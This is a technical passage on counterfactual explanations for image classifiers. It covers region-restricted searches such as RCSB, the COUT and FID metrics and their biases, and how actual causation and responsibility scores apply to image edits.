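This search can replace one body part with a different one, as in one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, where the donor's long legs replace the bird's head. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, addressed this with a second neural network that estimates whether two cells show the same body part. Their search favours swaps between matching parts and can draw on several donor images at once. To save time, it first discards the 90 percent of possible swaps that match least well.

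They tested each addition on CUB, using the markings of body parts that come with the photographs:

| Search | Swaps between matching parts | Mean swaps to flip |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| With part matching | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| With several donors | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 |
| With both, after discarding poor matches | 35.3% | 3.9 |

Part matching alone made the decision harder to flip, because the search had to skip some of the swaps that raised the target score most. Using several donor photographs made it easier, since one may show a wing that is hidden in another. The mean number of swaps therefore depends heavily on which replacements the method allows, so 5.5 does not measure how many parts must change to flip the decision. On photographs of dogs, the full method used slightly more swaps than the original, 6.6 against 6.3.

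Vandenhende and colleagues also ran a larger teaching study, with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species. Accuracy was 80.5 percent with their explanations and 76.7 percent with those of Goyal and colleagues. On image pairs chosen because the new method matched parts much better, accuracy was 82.1 percent with the new method and 64.3 percent with the older one. The larger gap is a poor guide to typical cases because the pairs were selected this way, but it suggests that people learn little from explanations that replace a head with a wing. Their method still searches for one swap at a time, which they name as a limitation.

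Later work has mainly narrowed the search. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) uses a segmentation program to keep swaps within the animal and starts with the cells that seem to matter most for the original class. On CUB, this reduced the mean number of swaps from 3.2 to 3.0 for one classifier and from 3.9 to 3.8 for another. The explanations are easier to read, but a search confined to the bird can't reveal that a classifier relies on, for example, a copyright caption. Goyal and colleagues did not restrict their search, and 97 percent of the regions it selected still lay on the bird. That is evidence about the classifier, whereas a restricted search would select only regions on the bird for any classifier.

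### COUT and the order of insertion

Studies that compare counterfactual methods often use COUT (Counterfactual Transition), an insertion test that needs less computation. *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022) introduced it to score whether an edit is both successful and sparse. The test sorts the pixels by how much they changed, copies them from the counterfactual into the factual image in batches, starting with the largest changes, and runs the classifier after each batch.

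Let $D(x)$ be the probability of the target class minus that of the original class, and let $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(T)}$ be the images along the way from the factual to the counterfactual image. For one pair of images,

$$\text{COUT} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=0}^{T-1} \frac{D(x^{(j)}) + D(x^{(j+1)})}{2}.$$

This score is the area under the target class's curve minus the area under the original class's curve. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means the first few batches were enough to raise the target class above the original class.

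COUT can distinguish between methods with similar flip rates. Sobieski and colleagues compared several methods on edits between zebras and sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses. One version of the method from *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* flipped 88 percent of the decisions but had a COUT of −0.06. Their own method, which confines the edit to a region, flipped about 95 percent and had a COUT of 0.74.

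However, COUT follows only one order of insertion, determined by the size of the pixel changes. In the first photograph of the bird example, suppose there are only two classes, a softmax converts the margin into their probabilities, and each region goes in as one batch. Inserting the head, then the body, then the twig gives a COUT of 0.08. If the edit turned a dark twig pale, the twig might go in first, and the order twig, body, head gives −0.54, even though the finished counterfactual has the same effect on the classifier.

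Inserting regions in only one order can also hide interactions between them. If the head goes in first and the body second, each raises the margin by 3, so they look equally important. If the body goes in first, it adds 2 and the head then adds 4. In the second photograph, inserting the head flips the decision at once, and the curve doesn't show that the body alone would have flipped it too. Three regions give eight possible hybrids, and any one order tests only four of them.

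Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* that an edit can get a good pixel curve by exploiting patterns that fool the classifier but mean nothing to a person. Khorram and Li's results support this to some extent. A standard adversarial attack, which adds noise designed to mislead the classifier, scored 0.47 on handwritten digits, while Goyal and colleagues' method scored −0.56.

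Zaher and colleagues replace the curve with a ratio: the rise in the target class's score divided by the amount of change in one of the classifier's internal layers. They compute it from the factual and counterfactual images alone, without hybrids, so it can't show which region was responsible. The original curve is still used, for example in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025).

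### Seams and unnatural combinations

The main objection to hybrid tests is that hybrids are not natural images. Putting a bulbul's head on a jay's body may leave a hard edge at the neck, of a kind absent from the training images. That edge can move the classifier's margin in either direction, so it can cause a flip or prevent one.

Khorram and Li make this objection to swapping patches between photographs. When they tested Goyal and colleagues' method, only 23.1 percent of its counterfactuals for handwritten digits and 14.5 percent of those for clothing reached the target class. They attribute this to the search failing to reach a high target score. But the search is supposed to continue until the edited feature map flips the decision, so Khorram and Li may have classified the assembled pictures rather than the edited feature maps. Goyal and colleagues present those pictures only as illustrations.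 Swapping cells inside the network avoids a visible seam, but it can create a feature map that no photograph would produce.

Seams are usually milder when both images come from the same photograph, because most outlines still line up. An engineer can soften them further by blending, which means blurring the edge of the region's mask to get weights $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and computing the hybrid as $\alpha \odot x' + (1-\alpha) \odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A blur that extends outwards also changes pixels outside the region, while one that extends inwards weakens part of the change. If the head has moved, blending leaves two faint outlines. More complex blending methods shift the colours of the whole patch to match its surroundings, which could undo the change under test if that change is a darker head.

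A diffusion model can also repair the seam by repainting it. Sobieski and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie that makes a rough counterfactual and then refines it with RePaint, a repainting program. Repainting a narrow band around the head hides the edge, but the band then contains pixels from neither image, and those pixels may affect the classifier's decision. Repainting the entire head replaces the change the engineer wanted to test, so the result is closer to a new search inside the region.

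Repainted images can also look unrealistic. When Sobieski and colleagues used RePaint inside chosen regions for the zebra and sorrel edits, the results had an FID of 63.8, compared with 8.0 to 13.0 for their own method. FID measures how far a set of images departs from real photographs, so lower is better. Both methods used the classifier's gradient to guide the repainting towards the target class. This guidance is appropriate when making a counterfactual, but a seam repair should leave it out because it could cause the repair itself to flip the decision.

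An engineer can estimate a repair's effect by applying it to the factual image without inserting any change. She repaints the band around the jay's own head and measures the margin again. If the margin rises by 1, a rise of 3 in the repaired hybrid is weak evidence that the new head contributed all 3.

A jay with a bulbul's head is not a natural bird, however well the image is repaired. If the engineer allows only realistic hybrids, she loses some rows of the table and can no longer compute the Shapley values, because their formula needs every combination. If she keeps all the rows, she learns how the classifier responds to those particular images, which may differ from how it treats real birds. The twig is less of a problem, since either bird could sit on either twig. The finding that the twig was unnecessary is therefore safer than any finding that depends on separating the head from the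 body.

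## How does a search restricted to one region work?

Reverting changes tests only the fills already in a finished counterfactual image. If an engineer pastes the bulbul's head into the photograph of the jay and the classifier still outputs "jay", she learns that this head was not enough, but another head might have been. The program that drew the head was also changing the body and the twig, so it could flip the decision without drawing a head that was enough on its own.

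The margin of the classifier from the first section starts at −1 and rises by the amount of change in each of ten cues. An edit that changes every cue by 0.11 raises the margin to +0.1 and flips the decision. One of these changes alone leaves the margin at −0.89, and removing one from the full edit lowers it to −0.01. Under a reverting test, therefore, no single change is sufficient and all ten are necessary. But if each cue has its own region, a search restricted to one region can flip the decision by changing that cue by 1.1. Each of the ten regions is then sufficient and none is necessary, as long as such a large change still looks realistic.

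In a region-restricted search, a program may change only the pixels inside one chosen region, but it may put any realistic content there. The engineer can skip the search if a realistic hybrid has already flipped the decision, because that hybrid proves the region is sufficient. She needs the search when the hybrid fails, or when she wants to test a region before any counterfactual image exists.

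### The restricted problem

Sobieski and colleagues state the task as drawing an image from a probability distribution:

$$p\bigl(x' \,\big|\, f(x') = t,\;\; (1-R)\odot x' = (1-R)\odot x\bigr).$$

Here $p$ describes natural images, and $R$ is now a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The first condition requires the classifier's decision to flip, and the second keeps every pixel outside the region unchanged. This search is a form of inpainting, which means filling in part of an image so that it fits its surroundings, with the first condition added.

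The search can change the image only within the chosen region. Unlike most counterfactual methods, its optimisation problem has no distance term to penalise large changes there. Each result is one of many possible fills. When Sobieski and colleagues repeated their search with different random noise, the average perceptual distance between two results was 0.06 to 0.07 for regions covering 10 percent of the image and 0.13 to 0.14 for regions covering 30 percent.

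### How RCSB fills the region

Their algorithm is called RCSB, short for Region-Constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridge. A Schrödinger bridge is a relative of the diffusion model, but an image-to-image bridge starts from a damaged image instead of pure noise and learns the path back to the intact one. For inpainting, it learns from pairs that consist of a complete photograph $x_0$ and the same photograph $x_1$ with noise in place of one part. In the version that RCSB uses, the images along the path are simple mixtures:

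$$x_u = (1-u)\,x_0 + u\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

Outside the region, $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the same, so the pixels there stay clean along the whole path. From the first step, the classifier can therefore use the surroundings, which it could not do if noise covered the whole image.

On its own, the bridge would fill the jay's head region with any plausible content, most likely another jay's head. To steer it, RCSB relies on a consequence of Bayes' theorem:

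$$\nabla \log p(x_u \mid t) = \nabla \log p(x_u) + \nabla \log p(t \mid x_u).$$

The bridge supplies the first term on the right, which pulls towards realistic images. The gradient of the classifier under study stands in for the second, which pulls towards the target class. In simplified form, the program runs as follows:

```
x_damaged = (1 - R) * x + R * noise
x_N = (1 - tau) * x + tau * x_damaged
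for n = N down to 1:
    x_hat = the bridge's estimate of the clean image, given x_n
    g = gradient of log P(target class | x_hat) with respect to x_n
    g = Adam(g)
    if n = N: G = length of g
    x_n = x_n + s * g / G
    x_(n-1) = w_n * x_hat + (1 - w_n) * x_n
return x_0
```

The simplest version of the method would compute the gradient on the noisy image $x_n$ itself. This works badly because the classifier learned from clean photographs, and its gradient on an image with a noisy patch can point almost anywhere. RCSB therefore computes the gradient on an estimate of the clean image, which it gets from Tweedie's formula:

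$$\hat x(x_u) = x_u + \sigma_u^2\, \nabla \log p(x_u),$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the noise at that point. The formula gives the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy one, weighted by their probability. For a single pixel, suppose the clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise of variance 3 has produced the value 2. The gradient of the log-density at 2 is $-2/4 = -0.5$, so the estimate is $2 + 3 \times (-0.5) = 0.5$.

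The gradients computed on these estimates still varied a lot in size from step to step, and parts of the new animal were missing. Adam, a rule used to train neural networks, smooths the gradients. It replaces each number in the gradient with a running average of its recent values, divided by their typical size. RCSB then divides every smoothed gradient by the length $G$ of the first one, so the first push has length $s$ for every image. Before adding this step, Sobieski and colleagues had to reduce $s$ from 1 to about 0.01 to avoid severe artefacts.

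The setting $\tau$ determines how much of the original content is kept. At $\tau = 1$ the region starts as pure noise. At $\tau = 0.6$ each pixel in the region starts as 0.4 times its original value plus 0.6 times noise, so the outline of the old head remains faintly and the new head tends to follow it.

Sobieski and colleagues added these steps one at a time on about 2,000 photographs of zebras and sorrels and measured FID, the distance from real photographs, after each:

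| Version | Problem it addresses | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the noisy image | | 46.4 |
| Gradient on the clean estimate | The classifier never learned from noisy images | 27.5 |
| With Adam smoothing | Gradient sizes vary from step to step | 23.1 |
| With division by the first gradient's length | Pushes have the wrong size, which causes artefacts and poor colours | 20.2 |
| With a start part-way | The program has to invent the whole object from noise | 16.1 |

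Most of the improvement comes from the clean estimate. The last drop in FID is harder to interpret, because starting part-way leaves more of the original photograph in the region, which lowers FID whether or not the new content looks better.

The weight $w_n$ controls how the classifier's influence fades. If noise accumulates at a constant rate along the path, $w_n = 1/n$, so the weight grows from 0.01 to 1 over 100 steps. At the last step the gradient has no effect, and the final image is the bridge's own estimate. Sobieski and colleagues chose to add the gradient where this weighting weakens it late in the run, because gradients added late tend to produce adversarial noise instead of visible changes.

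The published pseudocode computes the gradient for the whole image and relies on the bridge to leave the pixels outside the region unchanged. It never copies the original pixels back. Restoring them after every step would make the second condition hold exactly. An engineer would still have to run the classifier on the finished image, because the gradient only pushes towards the target class and doesn't guarantee a flip.

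### Three ways to choose the region

RCSB needs a region before it can start. The region can come from an attribution map, which scores each pixel's influence on the classifier's output. By default, Sobieski and colleagues use Integrated Gradients. For each pixel, this method averages the classifier's gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the pixel's change between the two images.

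Keeping only the highest-scoring pixels gives a region of scattered specks, so the program divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute scores in each cell, and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. A 256 by 256 pixel image divided into 16 by 16 pixel cells has 256 cells, so a region covering 5 percent of the image contains about 13. In a photograph of a squirrel, those cells covered the head.

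The main benchmark used cells of only 4 by 4 pixels, so a region covering 10 percent of the image consists of about 410 cells. These cells may not form a recognizable part, such as a head. Runs with larger cells still flipped 94.3 to 97.2 percent of decisions between zebras and sorrels, so small cells were not essential for this.

The choice of attribution map mattered more. The flip rate ranged from 86.0 percent for Occlusion to 98.4 percent for Saliency when regions covered 20 percent of the image. Occlusion covers patches of the image in turn and records how the score changes, so it finds the pixels that support the original class. Saliency uses the plain gradient, which shows where small changes affect the score most. The search follows the same gradient, which may be why changes within Saliency's regions flipped the decision more often.

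A region from an attribution map depends on the classifier, so it can't serve as an independent guess about what the classifier uses. An engineer with a hypothesis can name an object instead, and the segmentation program LangSAM will outline whatever the text prompt describes. For the photograph of lemons and other fruit from the first section, Sobieski and colleagues used the prompt "lemon" and allowed changes only inside the resulting outline. The decision still flipped to "orange", so the lemons are a sufficient region in that photograph. The other fruit may still have contributed to the flip, because the classifier's decision depends on the whole image.

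The prompt can also name something other than the original class. One photograph shows both a volcano and a seashore, and the classifier labels it "volcano". A search restricted to the seashore flipped the decision to "seashore" by making the water a lighter blue and adding shapes like stones. A tight outline also keeps the generator's errors out of the rest of the picture. For example, generators often draw hands badly, so Sobieski and colleagues edited only the snake when changing a night snake to a kingsnake.

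But outlines of whole objects can be too large. The bridge was trained on masks that covered 20 to 30 percent of the image, and its results get worse once the region exceeds 40 to 45 percent. Sobieski and colleagues discarded every image whose mask covered more than 40 percent in their tests with LangSAM. A face or an animal in close-up often covers more than that.

The third option is to draw the region by hand with a brush tool, which suits parts that a segmentation program may not find, such as a cat's paws. In a small study, 14 of 15 participants with a background in machine learning thought drawing their own regions could help them understand the classifier. Thirteen found the restricted explanations more useful than unrestricted ones from an earlier method. The study used examples from the paper's figures and collected participants' opinions, but didn't test whether they could predict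 the classifier's decisions better.

### The ImageNet benchmark

The main test covered three pairs of ImageNet classes: zebra and sorrel, cheetah and cougar, and Egyptian cat and Persian cat. For each pair, Sobieski and colleagues took all the training photographs that a ResNet50 classifier labelled correctly, about 2,000, and tried to flip each one to the other class. They compared RCSB with three methods that do not fix a region in advance. ACE, by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), refines a rough counterfactual with RePaint. LDCE comes from *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. DVCE (2022) corrects the classifier's gradient using a second classifier that resists adversarial attacks.

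Each cell below gives the results for zebra–sorrel, cheetah–cougar and the two cats, in that order. ACE and LDCE each have two versions, and the table shows the version of each with the higher flip rates.

| Method | Flip rate (%) | FID (lower is better) | COUT (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 81.0 / 95.0 / 97.0 | 67.7 / 74.1 / 107.3 | −0.25 / 0.12 / 0.34 |
| LDCE | 88.0 / 100 / 99.0 | 84.2 / 71.0 / 102.7 | −0.06 / 0.51 / 0.52 |
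| DVCE | 57.8 / 99.0 / 98.5 | 33.1 / 46.9 / 46.6 | −0.21 / 0.49 / 0.60 |
| RCSB, 10% of the image | 94.7 / 100 / 100 | 8.0 / 17.2 / 23.0 | 0.74 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| RCSB, 20% | 97.4 / 99.9 / 100 | 9.5 / 23.4 / 31.3 | 0.72 / 0.85 / 0.87 |
| RCSB, 30% | 99.7 / 100 / 100 | 13.0 / 30.2 / 41.1 | 0.70 / 0.79 / 0.82 |

Surprisingly, RCSB failed less often than the searches that could change the whole image, even though it could change only a tenth of it. Any region-restricted counterfactual is also an unrestricted one, so in most of the zebra and sorrel photographs where DVCE failed, a suitable image must have existed. The flip rates therefore depend on the search program as well as the classifier. Sobieski and colleagues took the figures for ACE and LDCE from the earlier LDCE paper and ran DVCE themselves, with settings they tuned on some of the zebra and sorrel images, so the conditions were not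 identical.

RCSB also worked on classes that differ mainly in shape. With regions covering 10 percent of the image, it flipped 97.2 percent of pretzels to bagels, 97.8 percent of hatchets to hammers and 98.9 percent of paperknives to wooden spoons. DVCE flipped 77.4, 92.8 and 88.2 percent, respectively.

Results varied more between classifiers. On the zebra and sorrel task with the same settings, eight of nine other classifiers had flip rates between 83.6 and 100 percent. The ninth was a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, and RCSB flipped only 36.2 percent of its decisions. Sobieski and colleagues think settings chosen for this classifier would do better, but they didn't test any.

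The high COUT scores partly follow from the restriction. COUT inserts the most-changed pixels first, so if only 10 percent of the pixels changed and the batches are equal, the hybrid matches the counterfactual after the first tenth of the test. For the other nine tenths, the target class keeps its final lead over the original class. A flip with a lead close to 1 therefore scores at least about 0.8, whatever happens in the first tenth. COUT is meant to reward edits to few pixels, so the score is correct, but for RCSB the engineer has imposed that sparsity before the search begins.

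### Why unchanged pixels lower FID

A similar problem affects the realism score. To compute FID, a program uses a second network to turn every image into a list of features, then compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those features between real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

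In this benchmark the real images are the factual images, so a program that returned every photograph unedited would get a perfect FID of 0. A program that changes a tenth of each photograph starts close to 0, even if that tenth looks poor. The table fits this explanation, since RCSB's FID rises with the size of the region in all three pairs.

A variant called sFID avoids comparing edited photographs with their own originals. According to Guo and colleagues, the program splits the photographs into two halves at random, edits one half, compares the results with the other half, and averages over ten such splits. With regions of 10 percent, DVCE's FID is 4.1 times RCSB's for zebras and sorrels, 2.7 times for cheetahs and cougars, and 2.0 times for the cats. For sFID, the ratios fall to 2.7, 2.0 and 1.5. Part of this fall is unavoidable because two different sets of unedited photographs also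 score above 0, which raises both methods' scores.

RCSB keeps its lead under sFID, but sFID only partly solves the problem, because nine tenths of every RCSB image is still real photograph, which looks realistic next to any comparison set. Guo et al. and Sobieski et al. both acknowledge that large unchanged areas can bias FID. Judging the fill would require scoring the region separately or asking people to find the edited part.

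### STEEX and semantic regions

Before RCSB, *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), introduced region-targeted counterfactual explanations, which restrict changes to chosen regions. Its generator produces an image from a map that divides the image into labelled parts, such as skin, hair and brows, and a separate code for the appearance of each part. The search changes the codes until the decision flips, and the user can limit it to the codes of selected parts.

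One example uses three faces and a classifier that scores how young a person looks. The table gives the score before the edit and after a search limited to each group of parts:

| Face | Original | Skin, neck and nose changed | Hair and brows changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

If the threshold is 0.5, both groups flipped the decision for every face, although the skin group lowered the score further each time.

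Two features of this design limit what it can test. The map of parts stays fixed, so new hair must keep the outline of the old hair, and the design can't test the effect of a haircut. The generator also redraws the whole image from the map and the codes, so pixels outside the chosen parts can change slightly. RCSB can change shapes inside its region and needs no labelled parts.

### Restricted edits with latent diffusion

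ECED, the method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), also takes its region from an explanation of the original decision. It computes a class activation map, a heatmap of the areas that support the original class, and allows changes inside a mask that covers the areas where the map exceeds a threshold. It edits Stable Diffusion's latent representation of the image, a compressed version that a decoder network turns back into pixels. At each denoising step, ECED combines newly generated content inside the mask with a noisy copy of the original outside it. It also sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the mask.

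The paper proves that the angle between the full gradient $u$ and this pruned gradient $v$ is less than 90 degrees. Since $v$ is $u$ with some entries set to zero, their dot product is $\lVert v \rVert^2$, which is positive unless $v$ is zero everywhere. A small enough step along the pruned gradient therefore still moves the decision towards the target class. But this is true of almost any region, including one that can never flip the decision, so the proof doesn't show that the search will succeed.

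Working in latent space also weakens the restriction. Even after ECED adjusts the decoder for each image, the decoder reproduces the background only approximately, so a flip could depend partly on small changes outside the region. An engineer can check for this by copying the original background over the decoded one and rerunning the classifier, though this may create a seam. ECED also prompts Stable Diffusion with the name of the target class, so some of what appears in the region reflects what Stable Diffusion associates with that class rather than what the classifier responds to.

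### Taking the region from a first edit

Two-stage methods start with an unrestricted edit and use it to determine where the final edit can be made. ACE derives its mask from pixel differences between the original image and the rough counterfactual, then repaints the masked area without guidance from the classifier. FastDiME-2, an extended version of FastDiME, takes its mask from the areas that changed most but still uses classifier guidance in the second stage.

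In *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026), Carlyn and colleagues derive the mask from gradients instead. Their program edits the latent code of an autoencoder until the decision flips or 25 steps have passed, and adds up the gradients from those steps. It then blurs the result and removes low values to get a soft mask, which allows partial changes near its edges. A second edit, of up to 500 steps, changes only the masked area. The size of the mask varies from image to image, whereas RCSB's attribution regions always cover a fixed share of the image.

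On 100 photographs of zebras and sorrels, the mask raised COUT from 0.56 to 0.81, while the flip rate fell from 100 to 99 percent. A mask from Integrated Gradients didn't help, with a COUT of 0.53. Even a mask based on a single step of the first stage gave a COUT of 0.78 and a flip rate of 98 percent, which suggests that the mask depends mainly on the classifier's gradient at the start and not on the finished first edit.

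The same experiment gives more reason to distrust FID. A version that edited pixels directly under an Integrated Gradients mask had the best (lowest) FID, 26.8, compared with 48.6 for the method Carlyn and colleagues recommend. Yet they report that pixel edits contained more artefacts and had no recognisable meaning, and this version's COUT was only 0.07. Its images stayed very close to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1, and that closeness lowers FID. The version ranked first even on sFID.

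### Masks that move during the search

Guo and colleagues object to fixing the region in advance, because a mask that fits an unsmiling mouth may cut off part of the smile. In one of their examples, a fixed mask produced an unnatural change near the corner of the mouth. Their method, MaskDiME, recomputes the mask at every step from the pixels with the largest gradients (the top 10 percent for ImageNet) and then widens it slightly.

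On the ImageNet benchmark, MaskDiME flipped 99.7 percent of the zebra and sorrel decisions and all of the others. It had a higher FID than RCSB did with regions covering 10 percent of the image: 32.5 against 8.0 for zebras and sorrels, 37.4 against 17.2 for cheetahs and cougars, and 36.2 against 23.0 for the cats. However, MaskDiME may have changed much more than 10 percent of each image, because widening a mask made of scattered pixels can enlarge it several times over.

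MaskDiME still produces a sufficient region. At each step it replaces everything outside the current mask with a copy of the factual image. The copy is noisy at first but has no noise by the last step, so the finished image differs from the factual image only inside the final mask. But the engineer learns where that mask lies only after the search has ended. To test whether the jay's head is enough to flip the decision, she has to fix the region before the search, as RCSB does.

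## What if several regions can each flip the decision?

After a search restricted to one region has flipped the decision, an engineer can return to the original photograph and try a different region. Sobieski and colleagues did this with regions they drew by hand. In a photograph of a cat, a search confined to the paws flipped the decision to "tiger", and so did a separate search confined to the snout. Both searches added a tiger's colouring.

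The paws and the snout don't overlap, so neither is a necessary region. Nor is any part of them, such as the nose, because a counterfactual that leaves the whole snout unchanged also leaves the nose unchanged. An engineer who tested only the paws might have concluded that this classifier tells cats from tigers by their paws.

Sobieski and colleagues flipped a classifier's decision on a photograph from "arctic fox" to "red fox" by changing either the ears and muzzle or the paws and stomach, so again neither region is necessary. But each region combines two body parts, so the result doesn't show whether changing the ears alone would have been enough. Another search, confined to the ears, could settle that if it succeeded.

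Their third example is a photograph of two cucumbers. Changing one of them into a zucchini flipped the decision to "zucchini" while the other stayed a cucumber. So the unchanged cucumber is not a necessary region, but the changed one might be, unless another edit, such as changing only the other cucumber, also flips the decision. This flip is harder to interpret than the other two because the edited photograph contains one vegetable of each kind. Both labels are correct, so the flip may depend more on how the classifier ranks the two objects than on how it tells a cucumber from a zucchini.

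Sobieski and colleagues picked these photographs and regions as illustrations. The examples show that one image can have several separate sufficient regions, but not how often this happens.

### Removing one change at a time

Suppose a program pastes the new paws and the new snout into the same photograph, and the decision flips to "tiger". The engineer might ask of each change whether the decision would have flipped without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. Neither change passes, because the decision is overdetermined, meaning that either change alone is enough to flip it.

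*Causes and Explanations* (2013) has a similar example, in which two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. If either match is enough to burn down the forest, it would still have burned if only one arsonist had stayed at home. If it takes both matches, each arsonist made the difference, and the but-for test gives the right answer.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) criticises counterfactual explanations for relying on but-for reasoning and so missing overdetermination. The criticism is fair if the engineer removes changes one at a time. But the paper's definition allows a but-for cause to consist of several events, so the two matches together pass the test, because with neither match there is no fire. The engineer can therefore fix the problem by also removing changes in groups.

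### Actual causes and responsibility

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states when a set of events is an actual cause of an outcome. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. If those events had gone differently, while certain other facts stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened. The list of other facts may be empty.
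3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The "other facts" are needed when one cause takes effect before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter, so her throw is an actual cause.

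Image regions are simpler because restoring a bird's old head doesn't alter the pixels of its body, so the other regions keep their actual content without having to be held fixed. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, defend this independence assumption by pointing out that covering a cat's ear doesn't change the pixels of its eye. An actual cause of a flip is then a minimal group of changes, meaning that removing all of them undoes the flip but removing only some of them does not.

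If either match is enough to burn the forest, neither is an actual cause alone under Halpern's new definition. The pair is the cause, and each match is "part of a cause". Two earlier versions let us imagine that the other match was never lit, which makes each match a cause by itself. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under his new definition is a cause under both older ones, and Kelly and Chockler call the parts causes. The choice of wording makes little difference to the engineer, since each match is a cause or part of one under every version.

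Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a score. In their example, a candidate wins an election, and each supporter is more responsible for a 6–5 victory than for an 11–0 victory. For image changes, let $k$ be the number of other changes in the smallest actual cause that contains the change in question. Its responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 0 if no actual cause contains it. In the 6–5 election, one supporter switching sides would reverse the result, so $k = 0$ and each has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch as well, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, adds that such scores roughly match how people assign responsibility.

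In the photograph of the jay where either the new head or the new body was enough for "bulbul", the engineer has to remove both to undo the flip, so this pair is the only actual cause. The head and the body each have a responsibility of 1/2, and the twig has 0. In the other photograph, where the flip needed both, the head and the body each have a responsibility of 1. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two photographs, whose Shapley values were identical.

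A change with a responsibility of 1 is necessary in the finished counterfactual, but one with a responsibility of 1/2 need not be sufficient. Suppose the margin starts at −1.5 and each of three changes adds 1. Any two of them flip the decision, so when all three are present, the engineer has to remove two to reverse the flip. Each change has a responsibility of 1/2, yet none is sufficient or necessary by itself. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes factors of this kind as a key challenge in finding the causes of complex events.

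The score also ignores how many actual causes a change belongs to, as *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out. Suppose a new tail flips the decision alone, while a new head and a new body flip it only together. If an edit makes all three changes, undoing the flip requires removing the tail and either the head or the body. Each change has a responsibility of 1/2, although the tail belongs to both actual causes and is the only change sufficient by itself. The paper proposes using a Shapley value instead. If every group of changes whose removal undoes the flip has a value of 1 and every other group has a value of 0, the tail gets 2/3 and the head and body get 1/6 each.

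Responsibility also depends on how the engineer divides the image. In the overdetermined jay photograph, suppose she splits the new head into a beak that adds 1.6 to the margin and a crown that adds 1.4. After she restores the old body and the old beak, the new crown and the new twig still keep the margin at +0.4, so she has to remove either the crown or the twig as well. This gives two actual causes with three changes each, and all four changes have a responsibility of 1/3. The twig's responsibility has risen from 0 to 1/3 without any change to the image or the classifier.

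### Locking what the first search changed

Testing the paws and then the snout requires someone to think of both. A program can look for alternatives without such guesses. It finds one counterfactual, locks the pixels that changed, and searches the rest of the image for another. If it finds one, changing the locked region is not necessary to flip the decision. Each further search that succeeds finds another separate region that is sufficient to flip it.

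Before locking the regions changed in the first edit, the engineer should revert changes until every remaining one is necessary for the flip. Otherwise, she may lock regions that didn't need to change. If the first search on the overdetermined jay changes both the head and the body, though either would be enough, locking both leaves only the twig and the background for the next search. That search may fail, and she would then count one sufficient region instead of two.

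The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), the method that Bender and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a lock into the search. For each new counterfactual, it starts again from the factual image and repeats these steps:

1. It moves the image a little towards the target class, using a diffusion model to keep it realistic. The gradient comes from a smoothed copy of the classifier, which is less likely to lead the search towards adversarial noise.
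2. It cancels changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual.
3. It restores original pixels in parts of the image to keep the edit sparse.
4. It runs the original classifier and stops if the decision has flipped far enough.

Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. An earlier counterfactual removed the bow tie, so the lock keeps it in place. The search could still change the hat or the background, but the sparsity step limits the change to the hat.

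In pixel space, SCE applies the lock by using RePaint to restore the original content wherever an earlier counterfactual changed it. In latent space, where a list of numbers describes the image, the lock allows only steps in directions that differ from the earlier ones. One way to do this is to scale the earlier change to a vector $u$ of length 1 and replace each new step $g$ with $g - (g \cdot u)\,u$, which removes the part of the step that points along $u$.

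If the pixel lock holds exactly, a second flip shows that the first region was not necessary. A latent lock rules out only a direction of change, so the second edit may alter the same pixels in another way. A latent lock is therefore useful when concept changes share a region, but it doesn't show which regions are necessary.

To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues made two counterfactuals for each image and compared the changes in known factors, such as the brightness of a square or the 40 facial attributes. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the lists of changes, the score is

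$$\text{Diversity} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2}{\lVert \Delta_1 \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_2 \rVert}.$$

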